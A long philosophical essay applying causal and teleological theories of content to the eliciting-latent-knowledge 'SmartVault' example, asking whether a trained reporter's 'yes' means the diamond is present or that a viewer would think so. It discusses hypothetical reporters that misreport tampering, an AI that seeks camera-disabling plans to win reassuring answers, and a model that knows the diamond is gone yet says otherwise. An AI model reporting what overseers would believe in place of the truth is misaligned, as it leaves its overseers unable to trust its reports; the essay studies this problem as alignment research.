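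Boghossian has objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. This is less of a problem for diamonds, which are physical. A bigger problem for the comparison with quus is that a human simulator's rule needs no extra clause, so it isn't artificial like quus. "Say what a person would believe" is the same instruction in every case, and it looks like a rule with an exception only when we describe it in terms of diamonds. Lewis could still count it as less natural, since defining a belief in physical terms takes much more than defining a diamond.

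### Would training find the plain rule?

Lewis's theory is about how to interpret a system whose dispositions are already in place, so it gives no reason to expect that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, will produce a direct translator. Lewis warns against reading the theory as a psychological discovery that people happen to think about natural properties, and it is not a discovery about networks either.

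Simplicity is a more plausible guide, because a training procedure can favour simple functions. Kripke objected that simplicity may help us choose between hypotheses about what someone means, but can't create the fact that those hypotheses are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out the simplest explanation of their past sums. The developers needn't worry about either objection, because they are trying to predict from the outside which outputs the final weights will produce.

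Whether a rule is simple depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Goodman's "grue" applies to things that are green before $t$ and blue thereafter, and his "bleen" applies to things that are blue before $t$ and green thereafter. For someone who grew up with these two words, "green" is the complicated one, since it means "grue before $t$ and bleen thereafter". Similarly, Lewis points out that any scientific theory, however complicated, can be stated as a single short axiom if we may invent a predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. His solution is to compare theories in a vocabulary that refers only to perfectly natural properties.

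A reporter has to build its rule from the features the predictor has learned, whether or not these are natural. Suppose the predictor has a feature $D$ that is active when the diamond is present. The plain rule is then just "yes if $D$", and the exception rule needs a second feature for losses that nobody could notice. If the predictor instead has a feature $K$ for "present or undetectably gone" and a feature $U$ for "undetectably gone", the exception rule is just "yes if $K$", and the plain rule is "yes if $K$ and not $U$". A predictor might well have a feature like $K$, because the footage looks the same in both cases.

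The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* argues more generally that neural networks' bias towards simplicity helps competent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour aligned with human values do so. In the vault, the same bias could help the predictor foresee unfamiliar robberies while leading the reporter to learn the exception rule. To know which rule the bias favours, the developers would have to know whether their predictor has features like $D$ or like $K$ and $U$, which they can't find out by comparing the two rules in English.

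## Can a causal theory tell "diamond" from "looks like a diamond"?

When we call one of a predictor's features $D$, for "diamond", we assume that something makes it stand for diamonds and not for the way diamonds look. According to causal theories of content, what a feature stands for depends on what causes it. In the simplest version, a state means whatever reliably causes it, so a feature that diamonds reliably activate means that a diamond is present.

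The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of this idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The picture looks equally like Judy and Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she, not her sister, helped cause it. Philosophers who defend causal theories want to explain content without presupposing any, so they can't appeal to what anyone means, believes or intends.

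In the vault example, a causal theory has to read "cause" loosely. The reporter answers before the vault carries out the plan, so the diamond's later position can't cause the answer. Facts that already hold, such as the lock working, cause both the answer and the diamond's later position. A causal theorist can still say that diamonds and "yes" are reliably linked.

But perfect fakes cause the human simulator to answer "yes" just as diamonds do. On the simple theory, "yes" therefore means "diamond or perfect fake", and the simulator is right to answer "yes" to a fake. Every other mistake also counts as correct, because whatever triggers a state becomes part of what the state means. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem.

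Calling fakes unreliable causes doesn't solve the problem. Robert Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that any cause becomes reliable once we describe the situation in enough detail, and that some mistakes are systematic anyway, as when someone always takes shrews for mice. The problem also arises without mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes someone think of dogs. The person has no false belief, but the thought is about dogs, not about the question that caused it. Similarly, a predictor's diamond feature might become active while the predictor infers what a burglar wants to steal.

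### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske offered a solution in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). It starts from a strict notion of information. A state carries the information that $p$ only if

$$\Pr(p \mid \text{state}) = 1$$

This alone would make error impossible, because a state could carry only true information. Dretske therefore separates a learning period from what follows. During learning, a teacher keeps conditions good enough for the state to occur only when $p$ is true, and the learner comes to rely on the state. Later, in worse conditions, the state may occur when $p$ is false, and the learner then mistakenly concludes that $p$.

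Some objections to this theory are weaker for networks than for people. Fodor objects that nobody can say when a child has finished learning a word, but a network's training ends with the last update to its weights. Cummins doubts that learners ever become perfectly reliable, but the SmartVault's reporter is perfectly reliable on its 1,000 easy cases.

Fodor's other objection does apply. Suppose a student learns a mental symbol for dogs, finishes training, and then mistakes a fox for a dog. The same fox would also have triggered the symbol just before training ended, so we could equally say that the student learned a symbol for "dog or fox" and happened not to meet a fox during training.

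The same argument for the vault goes as follows:

1. In the training cases, the reporter says "yes" only when the diamond is there, so $\Pr(\text{diamond} \mid \text{"yes"}) = 1$.
2. In the same cases, it says "yes" only when the footage would convince a viewer, so $\Pr(\text{viewer convinced} \mid \text{"yes"}) = 1$.
3. After training, a thief leaves a perfect fake, and a human simulator says "yes". This is a mistake if "yes" means that the diamond is there, but not if it means that a viewer would be convinced.
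4. The training cases support both meanings equally. Dretske's rule for choosing among the things a state indicates is to take the one that isn't nested in any other, but in these cases each of the two facts guarantees the other.
5. Suppose the training set had also included 50 perfect fakes. If the diamond was there in 600 of the original cases, the simulator would have said "yes" 650 times, and $\Pr(\text{diamond} \mid \text{"yes"})$ would have been only 92%. A direct translator would have said "no" to the fakes, so its probability would have stayed at 1.

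The actual training cases fit two hypotheses equally well, so neither Dretske's theory nor the developers can use them to choose between the two. Counting cases that *might* have come up in training separates the reporters, but the difference lies in what the finished network would do with a perfect fake, which is what the developers hoped to learn from the easy cases.

Appealing to the teacher's intention that the reporter learn about diamonds would explain the reporter's content by the content of that intention, so it wouldn't explain content from scratch. The intention also wouldn't have changed the outcome of training, because labellers who watched the footage would still have marked the fakes "yes".

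### A reporter with an "or" in it

Nobody seriously thinks the student's symbol means "dog or fox", but Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter whose procedure does contain an "or". They use it as a counterexample to penalising reporters for using states that the predictor computes late.

This penalty counts a reporter's own computation and all the computation behind the predictor's states it reads. A reporter minimizes the penalty by reading the states in order, starting with the earliest, and stopping as soon as some argument settles the answer. The developers want the reporter to stop and say "yes" only when it finds an argument that the diamond will be there. The disjunctive reporter also stops if it finds an argument that the human will *believe* the diamond is there.

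Suppose that in a typical training case the predictor needs 1,000 steps to establish that every bolt will hold and the diamond will stay, but only 200 to establish that nothing alarming will ever appear on camera. The disjunctive reporter says "yes" after 200 steps and skips the other 800. Its answer is correct because, in the easy cases, nobody can take the diamond without being noticed. The reporter doesn't need a proof either, since a rough, fast model that is sometimes confident would be enough. Christiano and colleagues note that a still faster reporter could say "yes" once it is clear that the human is very unlikely to be confident that the diamond is gone.

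After training, the shortcut fails when a robber disables the camera first, as in the earlier example. The vault's own AI could also cause this failure, because it searches for plans that look good and get a reassuring answer, and this may be the only kind of tampering that gets such an answer.

The disjunctive reporter says "no" only if the diamond is gone and a person could notice, which is the exception rule from the discussion of Kripke. A satisfactory theory of content should make this reporter's "yes" mean "the diamond is there or a person couldn't notice that it's gone", without giving the translator's "yes" a disjunctive meaning too.

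### Which link depends on which?

Fodor proposed a theory in 1987, and refined it in 1990, that compares a symbol's causes with one another instead of looking for a special period or special conditions. Foxes trigger the symbol for dogs only because people mistake them for dogs, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, a symbol "X" means X if:

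1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't depend on it in return;
3. this dependence holds at the present moment, and isn't just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier, even though salivation doesn't mean food. Fodor intends the three conditions to be enough for meaning, but he doesn't claim that every meaningful symbol satisfies them.

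Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* restates the theory in terms of possible situations. "Cow" means cow if there is a possible situation in which only cows cause "cow", and this situation is closer to the actual one than any in which other things cause "cow" and cows don't.

We can apply this to the three reporters by cutting various links and seeing what still produces a "yes". In the table, we assume that the predictor has inferred every swap from the plan and can tell when the diamond is there without relying on the footage.

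| Change | Translator says "yes" to | Simulator says "yes" to | Disjunctive reporter says "yes" to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Diamonds | Diamonds and fakes | Diamonds and fakes |
| Diamonds stop looking like diamonds on camera | Diamonds | Fakes | Diamonds and fakes |
| Fakes stop looking like diamonds on camera | Diamonds | Diamonds | Diamonds |
| The reporter's simulated viewer thinks the pedestal is empty, whatever the footage | Diamonds | Neither | Diamonds |
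| The reporter can't read the predictor's diamond feature | Neither | Diamonds and fakes | Diamonds and fakes |

The translator is the easy case. Fakes never make it say "yes", so there is no wrong cause to explain away.

For the simulator, the result depends on which causal link we break. If either diamonds or fakes stop looking like diamonds, the other still gets a "yes". If the simulated viewer stops trusting the footage, neither does. Cummins finds the same pattern with mice and shrews. Shrews trigger the symbol for mice because they look like mice, and we can break either the link between the animal and the look or the link between the look and the symbol. Fodor gets an asymmetry only by breaking the first link for shrews and the second for mice. Cummins admits that Fodor could stipulate this, but doubts that such a contrived definition would explain why the symbol means mouse.

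The disjunctive reporter raises a different problem. One change is enough to make it say "yes" only to diamonds. Making it say "yes" only to fakes takes two changes, because diamonds have to stop looking like diamonds and the reporter has to lose access to the predictor's diamond feature. If we measure closeness by counting changes, the situation where only diamonds get a "yes" is closer, so on Boghossian's restatement "yes" means "diamond". The reporter would then be making a mistake whenever it stopped early because a viewer would be satisfied. That is hard to accept, since stopping there is part of its procedure.

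### Does "yes" mean that someone would think so?

The simulator's "yes" is better read as "a person would judge that there is a diamond". Diamonds and fakes both produce a "yes" only by way of this judgement. If the judgement stopped producing "yes", neither diamonds nor fakes would produce it. But if diamonds or fakes changed their appearance, the judgement would still produce "yes" whenever a person would make it. The dependence therefore runs one way, as Fodor requires. On this reading, the state behind the simulator's "yes" is accurate even when the pedestal holds a fake, although it doesn't answer the owner's question.

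The same reasoning may imply that a person's belief "there is a diamond" is about a look rather than about diamonds. A person recognizes a diamond by its look. If that look stopped producing the belief, diamonds would stop producing it too. But if diamonds came to look different, the old look would still produce the belief. A human simulator would then be reporting that a person would judge that something has this look.

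Fodor replies that diamonds have no single look. People can recognise a diamond by its glint, a scratch test, a receipt or a jeweller's word, and with suitable background beliefs almost anything could convince them. Fodor doesn't think a simple symbol can mean such an endless list. Adams and Aizawa's *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997) challenges this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if a symbol is connected to dogs through many sights and sounds, there may be no basic link on which the others depend, in which case the theory gives the symbol no meaning.

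Fodor's reply may work for people, but it doesn't work for the simulator. All the evidence the simulated viewer considers affects the simulator's answer only through the viewer's verdict. In a person, the verdict *is* the belief, so it can't be a separate cause of that belief. Fodor can therefore say that people's beliefs are about diamonds while the simulator's states are about people's beliefs.

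The translator has a bottleneck too, because all its "yes" answers depend on the predictor's diamond feature. Any fake that fools even the predictor will activate this feature and get a "yes", much as shrews trigger the symbol for mice. If causes this close to the answer can count as its meaning, the translator's "yes" means only that the feature is active, and the simulator's "yes" means only that its simulated viewer has judged that a diamond is present.

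We could count only causes outside the system. The translator's "yes" would then be about diamonds and the simulator's about human judgement, but this restriction would settle much of what asymmetric dependence was supposed to settle. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober use "the hard problem" to mean choosing the right cause among rivals and the right distance along the causal chain at the same time. They examine this problem for 8 basic theories that define content by causes and probabilities, and for 240 hybrids of those theories.

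### Why would the wrong causes depend on the right one?

Fodor's second condition requires *every* other cause of a symbol to depend on the right one. But a well-placed electrode could produce the brain activity behind a thought of dogs even if dogs never caused it. The objection is stronger for networks, because a developer can set any activation by hand, whether or not diamonds ever cause it. Taken literally, the condition fails for every internal state of every network. Excluding such interference as abnormal would bring back the special conditions that Fodor wanted to avoid.

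Even for foxes and dogs, it is unclear what would make one link depend on the other. The natural explanation is that the symbol means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this uses meaning to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain meaning. Fodor's general defence is that the theory needs only a reliable link, described without words like "means" or "believes", whatever the mechanism behind it. Cummins compares this to defining "caloric" as the stuff that increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove, which isn't circular but doesn't explain what caloric is.

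Hilary Putnam doubts that the dependence is asymmetric. In *A Theory of Reference*, he considers people who pretend to be soldiers. As long as "soldier" means soldier, we should expect people to call convincing impostors soldiers. If impostors never caused anyone to use the word, the most likely reason would be that it meant something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't cause people to use it either. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always see through impostors, but they seem very unlike actual people, and so does a person who could never be fooled by a fake diamond.

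Boghossian mainly objects that Fodor can't say which possible situations are close without relying on meaning. His example is "water", which means H₂O, and an imaginary lookalike liquid called XYZ. Fodor argues that more would have to change for people to apply "water" only to XYZ than only to H₂O, because their intention to use the word for the same kind of stuff as their local samples would also have to change. Boghossian replies that a slight change to our nostrils might make XYZ smell foul and so be easy to identify, while making H₂O equally easy to identify might require enormous changes. Measured by physical differences alone, the situation where people apply "water" only to XYZ could then be closer. Fodor gets the right answer only if the change of intention counts for more, and a theory meant to explain content can't use that measure.

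The theory also has trouble with two things that nobody could ever tell apart, because any change that stopped one from causing a symbol would stop the other too, so neither link would be more basic. Fodor responds that a symbol can mean only what has in fact caused it. If a reporter was trained without perfect fakes, its "yes" then wouldn't cover them. But this is close to Dretske's learning period, and "footage that would convince a viewer" was also part of the training history. The response also stops helping once a perfect fake gets a "yes", because fakes are then part of the history. Boghossian makes this point with traces of an undetectable impurity in ordinary lakes, which would sometimes have caused people to say "water".

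### Cutting the links in a real network

Philosophers have to imagine what would happen if diamonds looked different, but developers can try some of these changes on a network. They could take a plan for which they know the diamond will be safe, replace the predicted footage with footage of an empty pedestal, and leave the predictor's other states alone. A simulator would switch its answer to "no", while a translator or a disjunctive reporter would still answer "yes". Developers don't need to recognise subtle tampering to run this test.

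Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two cases with nearly the same actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in only one. Developers could use this comparison to tell the translator from the disjunctive reporter. If the thief leaves a clumsy fake in one case and a perfect one in the other, the translator answers "no" both times, while the disjunctive reporter switches to "yes" for the perfect fake. The developers must know about both swaps, so the test covers only tampering that somebody understands. They could also record how much of the predictor's computation the reporter uses before it answers. A "yes" given before the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond would be a sign of the disjunctive shortcut.

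Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) would be easier to check, because it needs only a record of what happened. On this theory, a term for a natural kind, such as an animal species or a mineral, means whichever kind triggers it most efficiently. Suppose that a simulator answers "yes" for all 50 fakes and for 980 of 1,000 diamonds, because camera faults hide the other 20. If the fakes are moissanite, a natural mineral, then "yes" means moissanite, because moissanite triggers it 100% of the time and diamond only 98%. If the fakes are glass, which presumably isn't a natural kind, they don't count and "yes" means diamond. The meaning of "yes" would then depend on which material the thief chose.

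Developers could define closeness without mentioning meaning, by measuring how much retraining each change takes. Suppose 200 updates stop a reporter from saying "yes" to known fakes while it still says "yes" to diamonds, but the reverse takes 5,000. The link to fakes would then be easier to remove on its own, as Fodor's theory predicts if "yes" means diamond. But a different training method might reverse the numbers, and there is no obvious reason why either method should determine what the original reporter's "yes" meant. Retraining might also fail to separate the links. Cummins imagines people who learn that shrews exist and become unsure about mice too, and a reporter that had learned about fakes might similarly become less reliable at saying "yes" to real diamonds.

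## What does training make a reporter's answers mean?

Causal theories hold that the meaning of a reporter's "yes" is found among its causes. Teleosemantic theories instead explain a state's content by what evolution, learning or training selected that state to do, so the meaning of the "yes" depends on why the reporter came to answer that way. Like other theories of content, they aim to explain how a mental state can be about anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

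Selection gives representation a direction that correlation lacks. A map and a city match each other equally well, but the map is about the city because the mapmaker drew its lines to fit the streets. Training likewise adjusts a reporter to fit its labels. The difficulty is that the labels fit both the diamond and people's beliefs about it.

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) introduces the theory with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. Following Ruth Millikan, Papineau separates the producer of a signal, the monkey that calls, from its user, the monkey that responds. If the user responds to a signal $R$ with behaviour $B$, and the purpose of $B$ is to bring about a result $E$, then $R$ represents $C$, the condition that ensures that $B$ brings about $E$. Looking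 up saves a monkey's life if an eagle is coming, so the call means "eagle".

The monkeys' call means that there is an eagle even if clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. Suppose that 95 calls in 100 are false alarms. Evolution could still favour monkeys that are easily alarmed, because a missed eagle may kill a monkey and a false alarm only wastes a glance. The call's function is still to warn of eagles, because only the other five calls help the monkeys. Papineau compares this to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although nearly all of them die without doing so. The theory doesn't start from a signal's causes, so it doesn't have to separate the right causes from the wrong ones, which is where causal theories get stuck.

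### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but a healthy frog will also snap at a speck of dirt. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the brain state behind the snap represents.

Jerry Fodor used the frog case against teleosemantics. He argued that we could equally well say evolution designed the frog to respond to flies or to small dark things, so selection seems to leave open what the frog's state represents. One reply, which Papineau associates with Millikan, is that the state represents an insect because snapping helps the frog only when the target is an insect.

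But catching an insect doesn't help either unless the frog swallows it, and swallowing it doesn't help unless nutrients reach the blood. By the same reasoning, the state might represent food, something to fill the stomach, or even an aid to reproduction. Papineau avoids this problem by using Karen Neander's idea that each part of an organism has its own specific function. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it has done its job even if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. Similarly, the system that aims the tongue has done its job once the frog has caught the fly, whatever happens in the stomach, so the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

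Neander, who supplied the idea, concluded that the frog's state represents a small dark thing. Papineau traces this conclusion to Neander's assumption, which he rejects, that a trait in a healthy animal can't malfunction just because its surroundings are unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud hasn't misrepresented anything.

This disagreement stems from two ways of applying the theory. The first is based on how a state is produced, and takes the state to mean whatever selection favoured the detecting mechanism for responding to. The second is based on how the state is used, and takes it to mean whatever must be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed.

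User-based theories of meaning can give odd results. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an internal state that responds to red things and makes them approach. These kimu climb hills to watch the sunrise, where the snorf can't follow, so the mutation spreads. Approaching red things helps a kimu only when it leads away from snorf, so a user-based theory makes the state mean something like "no snorf this way", even though it seems natural to say that it represents red. Papineau replies that the theory's answer is reasonable if the state does nothing else. If the state also helped the kimu find apples and avoid blood, the condition behind all these successes would be redness, and the theory would imply that the state represents red.

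This reply helps with the SmartVault's predictor. Suppose its diamond feature feeds only into the prediction that the next frame will contain a glint. That prediction succeeds if there is a glint, and that may be all the feature represents. If the feature also helps to predict the result of a scratch test, a visiting jeweller's verdict and what thieves will do next, a single condition, the presence of a diamond, explains all these successes. The training loss is still the same under both readings, but a user-based theory can also consider what the feature is used to predict.

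### Why did training reinforce "yes"?

Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), covers learning as well as evolution. As Williams explains it, a behaviour counts as successful if it has the kind of outcome that helped to create or stabilise the disposition to produce it. The stabilising process may be natural selection, the survival of a single individual, or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small dark flying things, but this disposition persisted because those things tended to be flies, or at least nutritious.

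The SmartVault's reporter learned from feedback, so we have to ask why training reinforced its habit of saying "yes". Suppose the diamond is on its pedestal in 600 of the 1,000 training cases from earlier.

Suppose people label every case from the footage and make no mistakes. Training reinforces "yes" 600 times. Each time, the diamond is there, so the footage shows it, so a person believes it is there, so the label is "yes". The reporter's answer could track any of these four facts.

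We could vary the history to see which link matters. If lead pellets had replaced all the flies in the pond, the frogs would have starved and the habit of snapping would have disappeared. But swapping the diamond for a perfect fake before the first recording would have left the footage, the labels and every weight update the same. The diamond therefore affected training only through what the labellers believed, which favours reading "yes" as "a person would think the diamond is there".

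But the same reasoning applies to more than people's beliefs. If a bored labeller had entered random labels that happened to be the same, training would have gone the same way, so by this reasoning "yes" would mean only that the label is "yes". The reasoning would also apply to a child who learns the word "tiger" from a parent with a picture book. The parent would have approved of the same answers if every picture had shown a lookalike species, but few people would conclude that the child's word means "what my parent would call a tiger". Shea's criterion is about the causes that actually operated, and in all 600 cases a diamond was one of them.

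Neander's idea of specific functions settles the matter less neatly here than it did for the frog. Within the training process, the reporter's job is to match the label. If a labeller mistakes a paperweight for the diamond, the failure is the labeller's, just as the lack of oxygen was the lungs' failure. But the reporter later becomes part of the vault, where the owner relies on its "yes" to let a plan go ahead. That decision turns out well only if the diamond stays put, so the reporter's job in the vault is to track the diamond. Papineau could choose among the frog's systems because they are nested and the signal belongs to the smallest. The training process that shaped the reporter and the vault that uses it are not nested.

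The developers built the reporter to report on the vault, and Papineau accepts that things can get functions from their makers' purposes, as watches do. But this explains the reporter's content by the content of the developers' intentions, which is the same problem as with Dretske's teacher.

Now suppose that ten of the other 400 cases are the night-time ones in which the labellers mistake a glass paperweight for the diamond. Training then reinforces "yes" 610 times. The labellers' beliefs explain all 610 of these, but the diamond's presence explains only 600.

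The reporter's ten false answers differ from the monkeys' false alarms in their effects. A monkey's call can mean "eagle" and be false 95% of the time, but the monkeys gained nothing from the false alarms and would have glanced 95 fewer times without them. The reporter's false answers lowered its loss, so they are part of the reason it answers as it does.

Papineau discusses a human case that is closer to this one. Suppose most people overrate their own social standing, and the mistake keeps them enterprising. The belief then does some good because it is false. Papineau answers that the belief has two functions, to keep up morale and to guide action. It has to be true to serve the second, for example when someone is deciding whether to enter a popularity contest for a $100 prize. We could say that the reporter's "yes" also has two functions, to track diamonds and to agree with the labellers.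 But people act on their beliefs about their standing, whereas during training nobody acts on the reporter's answers. The training program only compares them with the labels, so agreeing with the labellers is the more plausible function. Friedl and colleagues proved that a capable enough system will repeat learnable labelling mistakes like these, and on this reading of its training history, it would be performing its function when it did so.

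The remaining possibility is to check the labels against the facts. Suppose a jeweller opens the vault after every plan, the developers use the jeweller's finding as the label, and 50 of the cases contain fakes that look perfect on camera. Training then penalises a "yes" in those cases, although any viewer would have said "yes". Whether the vault holds a real diamond, rather than what viewers believe, explains which answers training reinforces. The labels still depend on the jeweller's belief, so the earlier doubt remains for any fake that could fool a jeweller. Labels from a machine that measured how well the stone conducts heat would not depend on human belief, but they could also be wrong, since moissanite can pass simple versions of that test.

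### A simulator whose answers are about diamonds

Better labels change what the reporter's answers are supposed to track, but they don't determine how the reporter produces those answers. Suppose the jeweller labels 1,000 easy cases, none of which includes a convincing fake. Nobody watches the footage, so no viewer's belief plays any part in the training. Still, a reporter that works out what a viewer *would* believe matches every label. Training might produce such a reporter if the predictor already contained a good model of people.

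This reporter is a human simulator, and it will say "yes" to all 50 perfect fakes. But its training gave its answers the function of tracking the diamond, so these are false answers about the diamond, like an "eagle" call at a passing cloud. Even if the vault's AI later becomes so good at deception that 900 of every 1,000 "yes" answers are false, the answers will still be about the diamond.

A direct translator can malfunction too. If viewers' labels give the answers the function of tracking what viewers believe, the answers of a direct translator produced by the same training also have that function. It then malfunctions when it says "no" to a perfect fake, even though that answer is true and useful to the owner.

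The two reporters have the same labels and the same owner, so neither the labels nor the owner can give them different functions. A theory like Neander's, which bases function on the mechanism that produces the answer, can. The simulator's mechanism responds to whatever would convince a person, and it is working properly when it answers "yes" to a fake, so its answer represents only that a person would see a diamond. The translator's mechanism responds to the predictor's diamond feature, so its answer represents a diamond. But to apply the theory this way, the developers must already know which mechanism they have, which is what they were trying to find out.

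Teleosemantics may be more informative about the parts of a reporter than about its final answers. In Papineau's account of vision, some mechanisms detect edges and pass the result to others that assemble whole objects. The first represent edges and the second represent objects, because each has its own use in later processing. A simulator trained on the jeweller's labels might similarly contain a state that represents a viewer's opinion, and use it to produce an answer that represents the diamond. Its fault would then be that it bases an answer about the diamond on what a viewer would think.

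### Function and knowledge

Christiano and colleagues' sixth test for whether a model knows something is close to Shea's criterion, because both exclude accidental correlations. The test requires that a feature's correlation with a fact $Z$ be responsible for the model's lower loss, while Shea requires that the fact helped to stabilise a disposition.

The test for knowledge applies to the predictor's features, which training selected for forecasting footage, while the three cases above concern the reporter's answers, which training selected for matching labels. A simulator can pass the test and still give the wrong answer, because its predictor has a feature that correlates with theft, which improves its predictions, but its reporter doesn't use that feature. If the answer's function is to track the diamond, Christiano and colleagues are exactly right that the model knew the diamond was gone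 and said it wasn't.

If the answer's function is to track viewers' beliefs, the description no longer fits. In that case, the model knew that the diamond was gone and correctly said that a viewer would think otherwise. Christiano and colleagues guard against this with their first test, which requires the question to be unambiguously about $Z$ throughout the relevant training examples. Ten paperweights labelled "yes" make it harder to claim that the question meets this requirement. People always took the question to be about the diamond, but the reporter could learn what it meant only from the answers that training rewarded.

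### Whose world does feedback bring in?

Philosophers have had much the same argument about chatbots. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's internal states can be about the world in their own right, not merely because people interpret them that way. They derive two conditions for this from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

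They consider the first condition easy to meet. The world people live in shapes what they write, so a model trained on text carries second-hand information about that world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are also second-hand, but they are still about uranium. Grindrod doubts the larger conclusion but also sees nothing unusual in links to the world that run through other people's words.

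For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely. In their view, internal states survive this training because they carry information about the facts, so tracking the facts becomes their function. A model that often invents things can still have states about the world, which misrepresent the world when the model goes wrong.

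But judges can only reward what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) raises a similar challenge from within teleosemantics, concluding that the states of a model trained only on text prediction represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in the texts and in annotators' verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

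The two sides have different training cases in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière assume judges who make no mistakes, which is roughly the vault example with its error-free labels, while their critics describe the paperweights example. Actual feedback is a mixture of the two. Williams's view that feedback rewards truth is plausible for a question about the capital of Australia, which any rater can look up, but much less plausible for a subtle bug or an expert forgery. So the function of a model's answers might differ from one subject to another.

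"Human beliefs" also describes the target poorly when feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's own movements. They think some of these models' states persist because they help the robot bring about a certain result in the world. If a robot hand closes on nothing, it has failed, even if an observer believes it succeeded. These robots are the closest real counterpart to the vault whose labels come from a physical test.

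#### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction can be enough to make a model's states about the world in limited domains. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it might serve by doing so. There are vastly more descriptions than situations, so a model that tracks the situation needs far fewer parameters than one that memorises descriptions. This pushes training towards states that track the situation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of moves, where the rules of the game tightly constrain what can come next. They expect this effect to be much weaker in open-ended text.

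Their argument is compatible with Williams's view that a model trained only on prediction has the overall task of producing likely text. As in Williams's example of the writer who is bad at geography, the model's parts can have their own tasks, such as tracking a game board. The claim that pre-trained states represent only co-occurrence is true only if the model has no such parts in any domain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also answer Grindrod's objection that fine-tuning adds too little to a model's abilities to be what gives it content. In their view, whether a system has content doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is, since some very simple organisms have states with content and a sophisticated system might have none. Fine-tuning adds a standard by which answers can be wrong about the world. The SmartVault example supports them on this point. Its reporter may be a tiny part of the network,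 and its training may be brief, but before that training there were no answers to be right or wrong.

#### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a real process of selection and asks what it selects against. A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly goes hungry. When a language model makes a mistake, a rater compares the answer with what the rater believes and gives it a score. On Cojocariu's account, the model is connected to the world only through the rater. Teleosemantics gained its credibility from the cases of frogs, bees and bacteria, where the organism that has the representation also depends on it to survive. Cojocariu thinks the theory is no longer convincing when the system that has the representation isn't the one whose survival depends on it.

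A borrowed standard can't be the whole problem, because a truffle dog has one too. Its trainer decides which finds earn a biscuit, but the dog's excitement at a buried truffle is surely not about the trainer. Unlike a language model, the dog can smell the truffle. Cojocariu raises this difference as a separate objection. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas no actual fire has ever switched a language model's "fire" states on or off. For a chatbot that works only with text, this objection is more serious than the one about borrowed standards. It is weaker for the vault, because the predictor has a camera and removing the diamond will usually change what it receives.

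Cojocariu also imagines settlers who bring a language model to Mars. Their usage soon changes, and "outside" comes to suggest a lethal vacuum. The model goes on recommending a step outside for fresh air until somebody retrains it on Martian writing. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth carried to another planet, but such a map is still about Earth. Similarly, a frog moved to a laboratory where only pellets flew past would keep snapping at them, and a teleosemanticist would say that it kept mistaking them for flies. The Martian case shows that the model is out of date, much as Williams's model was when Poland moved its capital, but the model could still have learned about the world it came from.

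Both sides assume that people have words for each candidate meaning. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly or wholly alien, because training rewarded it for tracking features that matter for prediction or reward but that people never pick out. A reporter's "yes" might then have the function of tracking something that is neither the diamond nor the labellers' beliefs, but that coincided with both throughout training.

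### Identical weights, different histories

If content depends on history, then two physically identical systems can differ in content. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form an exact replica of a living person. The replica walks and talks like the original, but it has no history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that none of its states represent anything, which most people find hard to believe.

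Some teleosemanticists accept the result and say that we may reject an intuition that conflicts with a good theory, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Papineau prefers to say that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where nothing like Swampman exists. Similarly, being able to imagine water with a different chemical composition doesn't refute chemistry. Papineau concedes that if a swampman did turn up, teleosemantics would be false.

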